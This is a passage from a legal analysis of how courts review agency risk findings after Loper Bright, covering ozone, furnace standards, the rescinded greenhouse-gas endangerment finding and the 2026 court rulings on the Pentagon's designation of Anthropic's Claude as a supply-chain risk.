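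Roberts replied that Congress expects courts to handle technical statutes, and that courts did so before 1984 with the help of the agency's expert views. He also pointed out that Chevron applied even to ambiguities that had nothing to do with expertise. That is a good objection to Chevron's breadth, but it doesn't answer Kagan's harder examples.

Some of her examples are harder for the majority than others. A judge could treat "substantial restoration" as a flexible phrase and let the agency set the decibels and the hours. "Protein" is harder because it sounds like an ordinary term whose meaning a court can find. The FDA says that a protein must have more than 40 amino acids. A judge may agree that a cutoff is needed, but nothing in the word favours 40 over 50. Unless the judge finds that Congress left that detail to the FDA, *Loper Bright* requires the judge to call one answer the best.

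Desai, a law professor, thinks the decision matters more as a declaration of judicial independence than as a change in results. He points out that the majority never identified an agency reading that courts had wrongly upheld, and that judges can still consider agency expertise through *Skidmore* and delegation. The Congressional Research Service was less sure, citing evidence that agencies might lose more often in the lower courts without *Chevron*, but it added that judges could limit the losses by finding delegations more readily. Desai's prediction seems most plausible for statutes with flexible words. Under more specific wording, an agency that would have won under *Chevron* can now lose simply because the judges prefer another reading.

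### Is "unreasonable" law, policy or fact?

Suppose that EPA acts against the hypothetical solvent under the Toxic Substances Control Act and finds that a 2 in 100,000 chance of a tumour for each neighbour is an "unreasonable risk". The manufacturer accepts the estimate but says that so small a risk is not unreasonable. The result may depend on how the court classifies the dispute:

| The court treats "unreasonable" as | What it asks | What this means for EPA |
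|---|---|---|
| Law | Does the best reading of the word cover a risk of this size? | EPA can lose even if it explained itself well |
| Delegated policy | Is EPA's line within the statute's limits, and did EPA give good reasons for it? | EPA probably wins if it explained why 2 in 100,000 is too much |
| Fact | Does the record contain enough evidence? | The evidence can support the estimate of 2 in 100,000, but it can't show that such a risk is unreasonable |

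How large a risk must be to count as "unreasonable" seems best treated as a policy question delegated to the agency, since the Court gave "reasonable" as an example of a flexible word. In *Benzene*, Stevens similarly left OSHA to decide in the first instance when a risk becomes significant. But the manufacturer can argue that "unreasonable" is a legal term that judges have applied to careless drivers and doctors for centuries, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question for risk findings.

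Since 2024 the appeals courts have tended to analyze parts of the statutory phrase separately instead of classifying the whole phrase one way. The clearest example involving a risk finding is the D.C. Circuit's *Chamber of Commerce v. EPA* (2026). EPA had listed PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals, as hazardous under the federal law on cleaning up polluted sites, which covers substances that "may present substantial danger". According to the law firm Lowenstein, the judges interpreted "may" for themselves and held that it requires only a scientifically supported possibility of substantial danger. Another firm, Stinson, reports that they then reviewed EPA's scientific findings and cost estimates deferentially.

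The court also held that a "substantial" danger must be serious and real. According to Pillsbury, the court did not say how serious, because the challengers had not disputed that these two chemicals could qualify. The required degree of seriousness, which is the hardest part of the phrase to interpret and the part most like "unreasonable", therefore remains open.

### Ozone from Texas

The Fifth Circuit faced such a word, "significantly," in *State of Texas v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Under the Clean Air Act, each state needs a plan to stop emissions that "contribute significantly" to another state's failure to meet air-quality standards. The standard for ozone is 70 parts per billion. EPA looks more closely at any state that adds at least 1% of that, or 0.7 parts per billion, to ozone levels in a problem area. EPA rejected Texas's plan, and Texas argued that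 the 1% threshold appears nowhere in the Act and that *Loper Bright* required the judges to decide the meaning of "significantly" for themselves.

The court first ruled against Texas in March 2025 without resolving that argument, then withdrew its opinion and issued a new one in March 2026. In the new opinion, the court noted that Texas had used the same 1% threshold in its own plan and had found 16 places in Arizona, California and Colorado where its contribution exceeded it. Texas then applied a further test, under which its contribution would count as significant only if there was a "persistent and consistent pattern" of contribution on several days with high ozone.

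That test isn't in the Act either. To apply it, Texas traced the paths of air backwards from monitors in Colorado and found that only 6% of high-ozone days had paths reaching the lower atmosphere over Texas. EPA replied that Texas had undercounted, because each path is only the centre line of a much wider band of air. The judges concluded that whether the contribution was significant depended on "highly technical, fact- and policy-laden determinations", which courts review deferentially.

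The court still vacated EPA's rejection of Texas's plan. In January 2026, EPA had announced that it was reconsidering and had acknowledged using data published after Texas submitted the plan. The court could therefore no longer be confident that EPA had rejected the plan for the technical reasons it gave in court.

The court's reasoning about "significantly" is sensible, but the conclusion was easier to reach because both sides had used the 1% figure. The judges also had a 2014 precedent to follow, in which the Supreme Court held that EPA needs "leeway" under this provision because it must avoid demanding either too much or too little. The Fifth Circuit treated that holding as binding even though the decision had relied on Chevron. A state that rejected the threshold from the start, under a statute the Supreme Court had never interpreted, would have a stronger case.

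A different Fifth Circuit panel had taken a similar position in September 2025, in a dispute over an older Texas plan. That panel interpreted the provision independently but was "most deferential" to EPA's evaluation of complex scientific data, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Fifth Circuit Upholds EPA Disapproval of Texas Ozone Implementation Plan* (2025).

### Furnaces and chimneys

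In the D.C. Circuit's *American Gas Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2025), the judges disagreed about how much of the case was a question of law. The Department of Energy sets efficiency standards for appliances, but it may not adopt one that would probably take products with particular "performance characteristics" off the market. Older gas furnaces vent hot exhaust up an ordinary chimney and are about 80% efficient. Newer "condensing" models exceed 90% but need different vents, and installing those can require cutting through walls or giving up a closet. In 2023 the department set a 95% standard, which the older type cannot meet.

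The department said in January 2021 that the ability to use an existing chimney was a performance characteristic, but that December, after a change of President, it said that it was not.

Judge Robert Wilkins, writing for the majority, said that Congress had given the department "a degree of discretion" to decide. He agreed with the parties that a performance characteristic is something useful to consumers, but thought that what qualifies depends on the facts of each appliance. People buy a furnace for its heat, not its vent, and the department had found that customers could replace an old furnace with a condensing one in "all cases", though sometimes at a high cost. The majority upheld the standard.

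Judge Neomi Rao dissented. Everyone agreed that the standard would take the older furnaces off the market and that the two types vent differently, so she thought the only remaining question was a legal one, whether usefulness during installation counts or only usefulness while the furnace is running. She thought the ordinary meaning covered both. The statute also protects "sizes", which matter largely because an appliance has to fit, and the department had once set a separate standard for air conditioners that fit small openings in walls. She accused the majority of "*Loper Bright* avoidance" for finding an ambiguity and then deferring to the agency.

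The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *D.C. Circuit Splits on Application of Loper Bright to Furnace Regulations* (2025) raised a related objection. The majority wrote that the department's reading did not bind the court, but also that Congress had given the department discretion over what the term covers. In the paper's view, if Congress delegated the definition, the court should have said so and reviewed the department's choice for reasonableness; otherwise, it should have settled the meaning itself.

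The government switched sides after the change of administration in 2025, and Sauer, McArthur and colleagues (2026) told the Supreme Court in *Brief for the Federal Respondents* that Rao was right. In June, in *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy* (2026), the Supreme Court vacated the D.C. Circuit's judgment and told it to reconsider the case in light of the government's new position. That order doesn't endorse Rao's reading, so the legal question is still open.

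Rao made the stronger argument about which kind of question this was. Whether installation counts is the same question for a furnace, a dryer or a dishwasher, and no measurement will answer it. The Texas dispute was about how much ozone, on how many days, is too much. This difference suggests that the decisions can be roughly reconciled if judges decide what kinds of thing a statutory term covers and agencies decide questions of degree within it, though neither court put it this way. For "unreasonable risk", a court would decide whether EPA may count risks to workers as well as neighbours, and EPA would decide whether a risk of 2 in 100,000 is too high.

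The distinction will not settle every case, because a manufacturer can recast a question of degree as one of kind by arguing that a risk below 1 in 10,000 is not the kind of risk Congress had in mind. Judge Rao sat on the panel that unanimously upheld EPA's listing of PFOA and PFOS, so her insistence that courts read statutes independently is compatible with deferring to the agency on the science.

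### Applying a legal standard to agreed facts

A mixed question is one about how a legal standard applies to particular facts. Before the APA, the Supreme Court sometimes deferred to agencies on such questions. In 1944, for instance, it accepted the National Labor Relations Board's conclusion that men who sold newspapers on the street were "employees". Roberts acknowledged these cases in *Loper Bright*, but said that the Court had deferred inconsistently, and never on pure questions of law. He did not say clearly whether courts may still defer to agencies on mixed questions.

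The Supreme Court had a chance to clear this up in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026). Douglas Urias-Orellana had fled El Salvador after a hitman shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family. An immigration judge believed him but denied him asylum, holding that what had happened to him did not amount to "persecution". The only remaining dispute was whether the facts met that legal standard.

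The justices unanimously held that courts must defer on this too, upholding the agency unless any reasonable person would have to disagree. But they based this on the immigration statute. A 1992 decision had already applied a deferential test to the whole determination, and Congress then wrote nearly the same test into law. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a footnote that *Loper Bright* does not apply when a statute requires deferential review. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question* (2026) therefore treats the wider question as unanswered.

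The immigration judge had also used a rule that death threats count as persecution only if they cause significant suffering. Nobody challenged that rule, and the government conceded that courts would review it without deference. So even in this case, deference extended only to the application of the standard, while the standard itself remained a question of law.

EPA and OSHA could try to use this decision, since the statutes that govern EPA's chemical rules and OSHA's standards require substantial evidence. The argument has some force, but those statutes don't have the history that persuaded the Court. Jackson also stressed that asylum decisions depend mainly on what happened to one person. A finding that a chemical poses an unreasonable risk to millions of people involves much more policy judgment.

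### New arguments for an old reading

Under the Chenery doctrine, an agency must defend its decision on the reasons it gave at the time. This made sense for statutory readings under Chevron, because the agency was choosing among several permissible readings and had to explain its choice. If a statute has only one best reading, it is less clear why a court should care how the agency arrived at it.

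The D.C. Circuit raised this question in July 2026 in *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*. The case concerned a 2020 rule that lets a factory count emissions reductions as well as increases when determining whether a project needs a permit. Environmental groups argued that EPA had adopted the rule as a policy choice under Chevron and could not now defend it as the best reading of the Act. Judge Karen Henderson wrote that there was "reason to think" the Chenery doctrine no longer applies to pure questions of statutory meaning (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*, 2026). The court did not decide the point because it found that EPA had made the best-reading argument in the rule itself.

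The D.C. Circuit went further on changes of position in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, holding that once a court has determined what a statute means, it has no reason to ask why the agency changed its interpretation.

The government therefore has two ways to defend a risk finding, each with a drawback. If its lawyers argue that EPA's reading of "endanger" is the best one, they may be able to raise new legal arguments in court, but the judges owe that reading no deference. If they argue that Congress left the choice to EPA, the agency gets more latitude, but it can rely only on the reasons it gave at the time and must explain any change, as *Fox* requires. Under either argument, the lawyers cannot fill gaps in EPA's scientific explanation.

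### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim power of vast economic and political significance, so it can lose even if its reading of the statute looks natural. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan that would have moved much of the country's electricity generation away from coal. EPA had relied on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction", but the Court held that phrase too vague to support so large a change.

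Besides considering a rule's cost, the Court is more suspicious when the agency has found a new power in an old or little-used provision, when Congress has considered giving the agency that power and declined, and when the subject lies outside the agency's usual expertise.

A finding that something is dangerous will rarely trigger the doctrine by itself. The doctrine usually applies because of what the agency does with the finding, or what the statute makes the agency do. In January 2022 the Court blocked an OSHA rule that would have required about 84 million workers to be vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. OSHA had found that the virus posed a "grave danger". The majority did not deny that it was dangerous, but held that OSHA's statute covers workplace hazards, whereas people can catch COVID-19 anywhere. They said OSHA could still regulate jobs with a special risk, such as research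 on the virus or work in unusually crowded conditions.

A finding of grave harm can weaken an agency's claim that it has the authority to regulate. In the 1990s the FDA concluded that it could regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine, and found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court reasoned that if the FDA's statute covered cigarettes, the FDA would have to ban them because they were so dangerous. Congress had repeatedly regulated tobacco without banning it, so the Court concluded that the statute did not cover cigarettes.

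Automatic consequences also mattered in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), which grew out of EPA's greenhouse-gas finding. EPA read the Clean Air Act as requiring permits for large stationary sources of greenhouse gases once it regulated those gases from cars. It estimated that the number of facilities needing operating permits would rise from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million. The Court rejected EPA's reading, partly because it would expand permitting so much.

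The justices who accept the major questions doctrine disagree about why it exists. Justice Neil Gorsuch sees it as a way to protect Congress's lawmaking power, so a court may reject a plausible reading of a statute because Congress did not speak clearly enough. Justice Amy Coney Barrett sees it as common sense about context. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), she imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. Those words literally cover a two-day trip to an amusement park, but most parents would not have meant that. Justice Elena Kagan thinks the doctrine lets judges escape a statute's text when they dislike the result.

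The disagreement between Barrett and Gorsuch over the major questions doctrine matters more now that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves. Barrett treats the doctrine as one of the tools for finding that reading. Under Gorsuch's version, an agency could have the best reading and still lose because the authorization was not clear enough. Kagan's criticism has some force against Gorsuch's version, because nobody has defined how large a question must be or how clear the authorization must be, and a judge who dislikes a rule can easily call it major.

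An order that takes one solvent off the market should be safe on any of these views, since EPA has long restricted individual chemicals. EPA would need much clearer authorization from Congress to use the same finding to claim control over every factory that handles solvents, even if it were right about the danger.

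## Whether the precautionary reading survives without Chevron

The D.C. Circuit decided *Ethyl* eight years before the Supreme Court created Chevron deference, so *Loper Bright* did not overrule anything *Ethyl* directly relied on. But Judge Wright invoked an older kind of deference to EPA's reading of the statute, and a manufacturer can now ask how much of his opinion stands without that deference.

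Most of the precautionary reading survives without Chevron, because Wright relied mainly on the ordinary meaning of "endanger" and the rest of the Act. It is weakest on how large the risk must be, where he simply accepted EPA's view.

The 1977 amendment largely fixed that weakness by leaving the question to "the judgment of the Administrator", the kind of wording that still gives an agency discretion under *Loper Bright*. The Supreme Court also supported the precautionary reading in *Massachusetts v. EPA* when it treated the amendment as an approval of *Ethyl*.

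Opponents can answer that a statute that lets an agency act on uncertain evidence may still not cover the kind of harm at issue, and that the 1977 amendment does not help an agency whose statute uses different words. Greenhouse gases are the best test so far, because EPA refused to find them dangerous, then found that they were, then withdrew that finding, each time under the same sentence of the Clean Air Act.

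### Refusing to decide

That sentence, section 202(a)(1), requires EPA to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in the Administrator's judgment, helps to cause pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" public health or welfare. In 1999 nineteen environmental groups asked EPA to apply the provision to carbon dioxide and three other greenhouse gases. EPA refused in 2003. According to EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency said that greenhouse gases were not "air pollutants" under the Act. It added that even if they were, it would not regulate them, because rules for cars alone would be piecemeal and would undercut President George W. Bush's policy of voluntary measures, research and international negotiation.

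The Supreme Court ruled against EPA five to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that the Clean Air Act's definition of "air pollutant" plainly covers greenhouse gases. He called the Court's review of a refusal to make a rule "extremely limited", but EPA still had to base its reasons on the statute. The President's negotiating strategy had no bearing on whether the gases contribute to dangerous air pollution.

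EPA could now find that the gases endanger people, in which case it had to regulate them, or find that they do not. Otherwise it had to reasonably explain why it could not or would not decide. If the scientific uncertainty was "so profound" that EPA could not make a reasoned judgment, it had to say so. EPA could not wait merely because some uncertainty remained. The Court did not decide whether the gases were dangerous.

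Justice Scalia objected in dissent that the statute doesn't limit EPA's reasons for putting off a judgment. He has a point, since section 202(a)(1) sets no deadline. But if any reason for delay were good enough, an agency could permanently escape a duty to regulate by never deciding whether the duty applied.

The precautionary reading makes it harder for an agency to claim profound uncertainty. Suppose again that credible models put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 5% and 30%. If the statute requires harm to be probable, the agency can decline to act because every estimate is too low. But under a statute that uses the word "endanger", even 1% may be too much when the disaster is bad enough, so the agency can't easily claim that it is unable to judge. It would have to explain why none of the models should be believed.

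### The 2009 finding

After another change of President, EPA made the finding in December 2009. It defined the air pollution as the combined concentration of six long-lived gases in the world's atmosphere, and found that this endangered Americans through heat waves, ground-level ozone, extreme weather, rising seas and damage to farming and water supplies. It then found that American vehicles contributed to this pollution because they produced 4.3% of the world's annual greenhouse-gas emissions. EPA admitted that it would usually expect a larger share, but said that every source of a global problem had to do its part, or no country or industry would be accountable.

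EPA was fairly open about what it did not know. It relied heavily on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, and projected warming of 1.8 to 4°C by 2100, with an outer range of 1.1 to 6.4°C. Following *Ethyl*, it weighed the likelihood of harms against their severity and did not wait for certainty. It left out water vapour because scientists understood its effects poorly. It also left out people's efforts to adapt because it thought nobody could predict them, and acknowledged that its analysis might not match real conditions as a result. Ignoring adaptation probably overstates the harm, but because EPA disclosed the choice, critics could challenge it specifically.

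In *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012), a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel upheld EPA's endangerment finding. Opposing states had argued that EPA acted arbitrarily because it never gave a number, such as the concentration of gases or the amount of warming at which danger begins. The court replied that the Clean Air Act requires no minimum threshold and that EPA could accept a lower probability of harm when the harm would be more severe, as in *Ethyl*. It attributed the missing number to the Act's "precautionary thrust" and to the many uncertain variables in climate science.

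It seems right not to set a numerical threshold for a harm that grows gradually. If each extra tenth of a degree does somewhat more damage, any figure EPA picked as the start of danger would be a policy choice presented as a measurement. But without a threshold, challengers can't tell what evidence would have led EPA to find no danger.

The court also held that EPA could use the IPCC's reviews without redoing the research, and that awkward consequences for other parts of the Act were no reason to withhold the finding. The Supreme Court later agreed to hear only the dispute over permits for factories and power plants, which it decided in *Utility Air*.

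### The grounds for withdrawing it

On 18 February 2026, EPA published a rule that withdrew the finding and repealed every greenhouse-gas standard for vehicles. In its 2025 proposal, EPA had also argued that the science was too uncertain, relying on a report by five outside scientists engaged by the Energy Department. A federal court then ruled that this group had violated the law requiring advisory committees to be open and balanced, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. In the final rule, EPA said its Administrator still had concerns about the science but was not basing the decision on them, so the D.C. Circuit does not have to decide whether climate change is dangerous.

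| Ground | Status in the final rule | How a court reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| "Air pollution" means pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure | Adopted | Law: the court finds the best reading itself |
| EPA must make the finding and set standards together, and must judge danger and contribution as one chain | Adopted | Law |
| Congress did not clearly authorize EPA to decide climate policy | Adopted | Law, under the major questions doctrine |
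| Vehicle limits achieve so little that the emissions do not "contribute" to the danger | Adopted | The court decides what "contribute" means and checks whether the modelling is reasonable |
| The standards cost too much for what they achieve | Adopted, as a reason to repeal the standards only | Policy: arbitrary-and-capricious review |
| The climate science is too uncertain | Proposed, then dropped | Fact: arbitrary-and-capricious review, with the fuller explanation that *Fox* requires |

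### Whether a global harm counts

EPA's main argument is that section 202 covers pollution such as smog, carbon monoxide and acid rain, which harms the people and places exposed to it. Greenhouse gases at these concentrations do not harm people who breathe them. EPA points out that the pollutants Congress named in the section all cause harm through exposure, and that the agency issued at least fifteen rules under the section before 2009 without regulating for climate change. It adds that Congress wrote separate provisions when it wanted to address foreign emissions or the ozone layer.

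EPA accepts the core of *Ethyl*, that it may regulate before harm occurs and when harm is not certain. But it argues that the phrase "may reasonably be anticipated", which Congress added in 1977, brings in proximate cause, which limits how remote a consequence can be. On this view, the Act does not allow EPA to regulate a harm that would result only from a long and indirect chain of causes.

The distinction is coherent, but the legislative history weighs against it. Congress added those words to endorse *Ethyl*, so it would be odd if they also reduced EPA's power. A long chain can also be more certain than a short one. Four independent steps that are each 95% certain are together about 81% certain (0.95⁴), which is better than a single step at 50%. Finally, courts developed proximate cause mainly to limit who has to pay damages, and that is a separate question from what dangers an agency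 may guard against.

The text is more evenly balanced. The Act says that effects on "welfare" include effects on "climate". EPA replies that "climate" then meant the prevailing weather in a particular region, but warming in Arizona fits that definition wherever the gases came from. The separate provisions on foreign emissions are better evidence for EPA, because they suggest that Congress mentioned international problems when it had them in mind.

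*Massachusetts* is the biggest obstacle to reading "air pollution" to exclude climate change. EPA now says that the Court interpreted only "air pollutant" and never decided what "air pollution" covers. That fairly describes the narrow holding, but the Court also said that EPA had "statutory authority to regulate the emission of such gases from new motor vehicles", and it sent EPA back to consider whether those gases were dangerous. If "air pollution" excludes climate change, the only lawful answer was no. Scalia argued in dissent that a build-up of gases in the upper atmosphere is not air pollution in the ordinary sense, and the majority replied that the Act does not distinguish between layers of the atmosphere.

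The D.C. Circuit must follow *Massachusetts*, but the Supreme Court can overrule it. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which represents truckers and other businesses defending the rescission, wants the Court to do so. The government has so far not asked for this.

EPA's procedural arguments matter less. The 4.3% figure did include old vehicles, although section 202 covers only new ones. That is a mismatch, but the standards would in time reach the whole fleet as new vehicles replace old ones. If EPA won on this point alone, a later Administrator could make the finding again with better figures and standards attached.

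### Finding and standards under the major questions doctrine

EPA also argues that Congress never clearly authorized it to choose the country's response to climate change. It says that its standards increasingly pushed carmakers towards electric vehicles, much as the plan in *West Virginia* pushed power companies away from coal. It adds that Congress considered but did not pass bills in 2007 and 2009 that would have told the agency to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles.

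The comparison is a stronger argument against the strictest standards than against the endangerment finding. In *Massachusetts*, the Court distinguished the tobacco case because regulating car emissions would not lead to anything as extreme as a ban. In *Utility Air*, it described adding greenhouse gases to the existing vehicle rules as a "modest step". The Salata Institute's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission* says the Supreme Court has never suggested since then that EPA lacks authority over greenhouse gases.

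EPA answers that the finding and the standards belong together because the finding makes standards compulsory. But the finding requires EPA to set some standard, not one that carmakers can meet only by giving up petrol engines. A court can strike down a standard that strict and leave the finding in place.

### Whether the standards were futile

EPA modelled what would happen if every car, truck and bus in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases. By 2100 the world would be 0.037°C cooler than otherwise and the sea 1.4 cm lower. To illustrate what real standards might achieve, EPA uses about half that cooling, or 0.019°C. It calls these effects de minimis, meaning legally too trivial to count, and notes that the average global temperature varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025.

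The effect could be harmful even though that variation would make it hard to detect. The formaldehyde studies were likewise too small to reveal the risk the Commission had estimated. A better measure is the vehicles' share of the expected damage. EPA's model predicts about 1.28°C of further warming between 2027 and 2100, so 0.037°C is about 3% of it and 0.019°C about 1.5%. If that warming killed a million people, and deaths rose in proportion to temperature, the vehicles would account for about 29,000 of the deaths.

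EPA cites decisions that treated effects of about 1% as trivial. A fixed percentage is hard to reconcile with *Ethyl*, which made the severity of the harm part of the test. But Wright also required car exhaust to contribute significantly to people's total lead, and exhaust then accounted for about 90% of the lead in the air. *Ethyl* doesn't settle whether 3% of a much larger harm is enough.

The statute's wording favours a low threshold for contribution. Section 202 requires only that vehicles "contribute", whereas the section on factories and power plants adds the word "significantly". EPA argues that general words never cover trivial matters. But a global problem can consist almost entirely of small contributions, so a strict test could exempt nearly every source. The D.C. Circuit made a similar point about power plants in 2021, in a decision that the Supreme Court reversed on other grounds.

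EPA would get more deference for its claim that the standards are unreasonable even if the finding was lawful, because that claim is a policy judgment. But under the statute, EPA "shall" set standards once it makes the finding, so the agency would have to explain how it can have a valid finding and no standards. EPA also says that the standards cost trillions of dollars, but that it did not rely on its own cost analysis for any part of the rule, so challengers will ask where the figure comes from.

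### The case in the D.C. Circuit

Health and environmental groups sued on the day the rule appeared, in *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, No. 26-1037. Eighteen young people, an electric-vehicle trade association and a coalition of 24 states and various local governments filed their own petitions. Hopkins (2026) treats the dispute as a question under *Fox* of whether EPA gave good enough reasons for abandoning a scientific determination. That description would better fit a withdrawal on scientific grounds, because EPA has much less to explain if the court agrees that the statute never allowed the finding. EPA applies the same reasoning to the $211 billion that, according to commenters, companies had invested in reliance on its rules.

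The main procedural dispute is over futility, because EPA did its new modelling after the comment period had closed. On 16 April 2026, sixteen groups asked EPA to reconsider, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). They had a legal reason to go to EPA first, since the Clean Air Act generally bars courts from hearing objections that nobody has raised with the agency. Environmental groups also asked the court to delay briefing proposals for 90 days, according to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*. On 22 April the court said it would not call for those proposals until it had resolved any preliminary motions, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026).

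On 29 July most of the challengers asked the court to suspend the case for 30 days. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes their objection that EPA had relied on "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs". Menton, who supports the rescission, considers the objection trivial and suspects the challengers of delaying until a new President can reverse the rescission.

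EPA said in the rule that it had asked for comments on futility and that commenters' own models gave similar results. This is a good answer if the new figures only confirmed what people had already debated, but a weaker one if the conclusion depends on choices that nobody outside EPA could test, such as the assumption that real standards would achieve half the modelled effect.

Losing on futility would not necessarily invalidate the rescission, because EPA says each ground is sufficient by itself. But *Eliminating the Foundation* (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2026) criticizes EPA for intertwining its justifications, and EPA does use the modelling to support its reading of the statute. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026), a post on a website critical of climate policy, reports that in mid-August the court had still not ruled on the motions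 or scheduled briefs on the merits. *GHG Standards Repeal* (Johansson, 2026) reports that there was no final decision in early December.

### The same review in each direction

EPA has read the same statutory words in opposite ways, and under *Loper Bright* courts defer to neither reading. EPA argues that its practice before 2009 deserves extra weight because courts give more respect to an early and consistent reading. But EPA claimed the power at issue in a 1998 memorandum, denied it in 2003, claimed it again in 2009 and denied it again in 2026. Because its position has changed so often, courts have little reason to respect any of its readings.

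Courts review the facts just as even-handedly under *Ethyl* and *State Farm*. An agency that finds the evidence too weak must justify that conclusion, as it must justify a finding of danger.

In practice, it is still easier for an agency to decline to make a finding than to withdraw one. An agency that has never made a finding can decline with fairly little explanation, because judicial review of refusals is so limited. Once it has made the finding, *Fox* requires it to address its earlier factual findings before contradicting them. Some statutes even prohibit withdrawal. In *NRDC v. Regan* (2023), the D.C. Circuit held that the Safe Drinking Water Act did not let EPA withdraw a decision to regulate a drinking-water contaminant. EPA argues, convincingly, that section 202 has no comparable sequence of steps and deadlines.

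A legal ground is therefore attractive to an agency that wants to withdraw a finding. The agency gives up deference but does not have to rebut any science. The withdrawal is also harder to undo. If EPA had withdrawn the finding because it thought the evidence too weak, a later Administrator could have restored it with better evidence. If the courts accept EPA's main legal argument, future administrations could not regulate greenhouse gases under the Act, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program points out. That would change only if Congress amended the law or the Supreme Court reversed its position.

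### Statutes that use other words

Outside the Clean Air Act, an agency cannot rely on the 1977 amendment, and it can no longer win by showing that its reading is reasonable. The statute must contain words that a judge will independently read as precautionary. "Endanger" is probably enough, because Wright's argument from ordinary meaning applies wherever Congress uses the word. "May" also helps, as it did in the 2026 case about PFOA and PFOS. "Likely" does not help, as the ruling against the fisheries service in *Maine Lobstermen* shows.

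How much risk counts as endangerment will be harder to settle under statutes that say "endanger" but do not mention an official's judgment. A court may decide that the minimum risk is a legal question, and *Ethyl* sets no figure for it. The agency's best argument is that "endanger" is a flexible word, like "reasonable", that leaves the agency room to judge.

The major questions doctrine applies regardless of the statute's wording, so even a judge who reads "endanger" as Wright did could reject an order that reaches far beyond the dangerous product.

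## Two courts review a finding that an AI supplier is a risk

In 2026 two federal courts reviewed Department of Defense findings that Claude, a family of AI models from Anthropic, was a national-security risk. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had excluded Claude under two similar statutes. One court upheld the exclusion under the first statute, and the other struck it down under the second.

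### The dispute over Claude

The department began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

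In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The department objected to giving a supplier a veto over lawful military operations.

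On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth made formal determinations under the two statutes, and the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

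The formal reasons came mainly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it felt its "redlines" had been crossed. He also cited Anthropic's contract terms, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an overseas operation. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

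### Two definitions of the same risk

Both statutes let the Secretary exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", but they define it differently:

| | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | 10 U.S.C. 3252 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "Any person" | "An adversary" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it |
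| What the Secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Main safeguard | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which can wait in an urgent case | A report to Congress that discusses the less intrusive measures considered |
| Where the supplier sues | Only in the D.C. Circuit | In a district court, under the APA |

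Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in the Northern District of California, set aside the section 3252 designation. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, in an opinion joined by Judge Rao, said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252, so both rulings can be right about their own statutes.

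### Whether an open restriction counts

Anthropic argued in the D.C. Circuit that section 4713 was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, and that an American company that openly states its terms is neither. Katsas interpreted the statute himself, as *Loper Bright* requires. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, he took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On that reading, a company that trains a model not to do certain things manipulates its design to deny some of its functions. Katsas assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on what the company does, not why.

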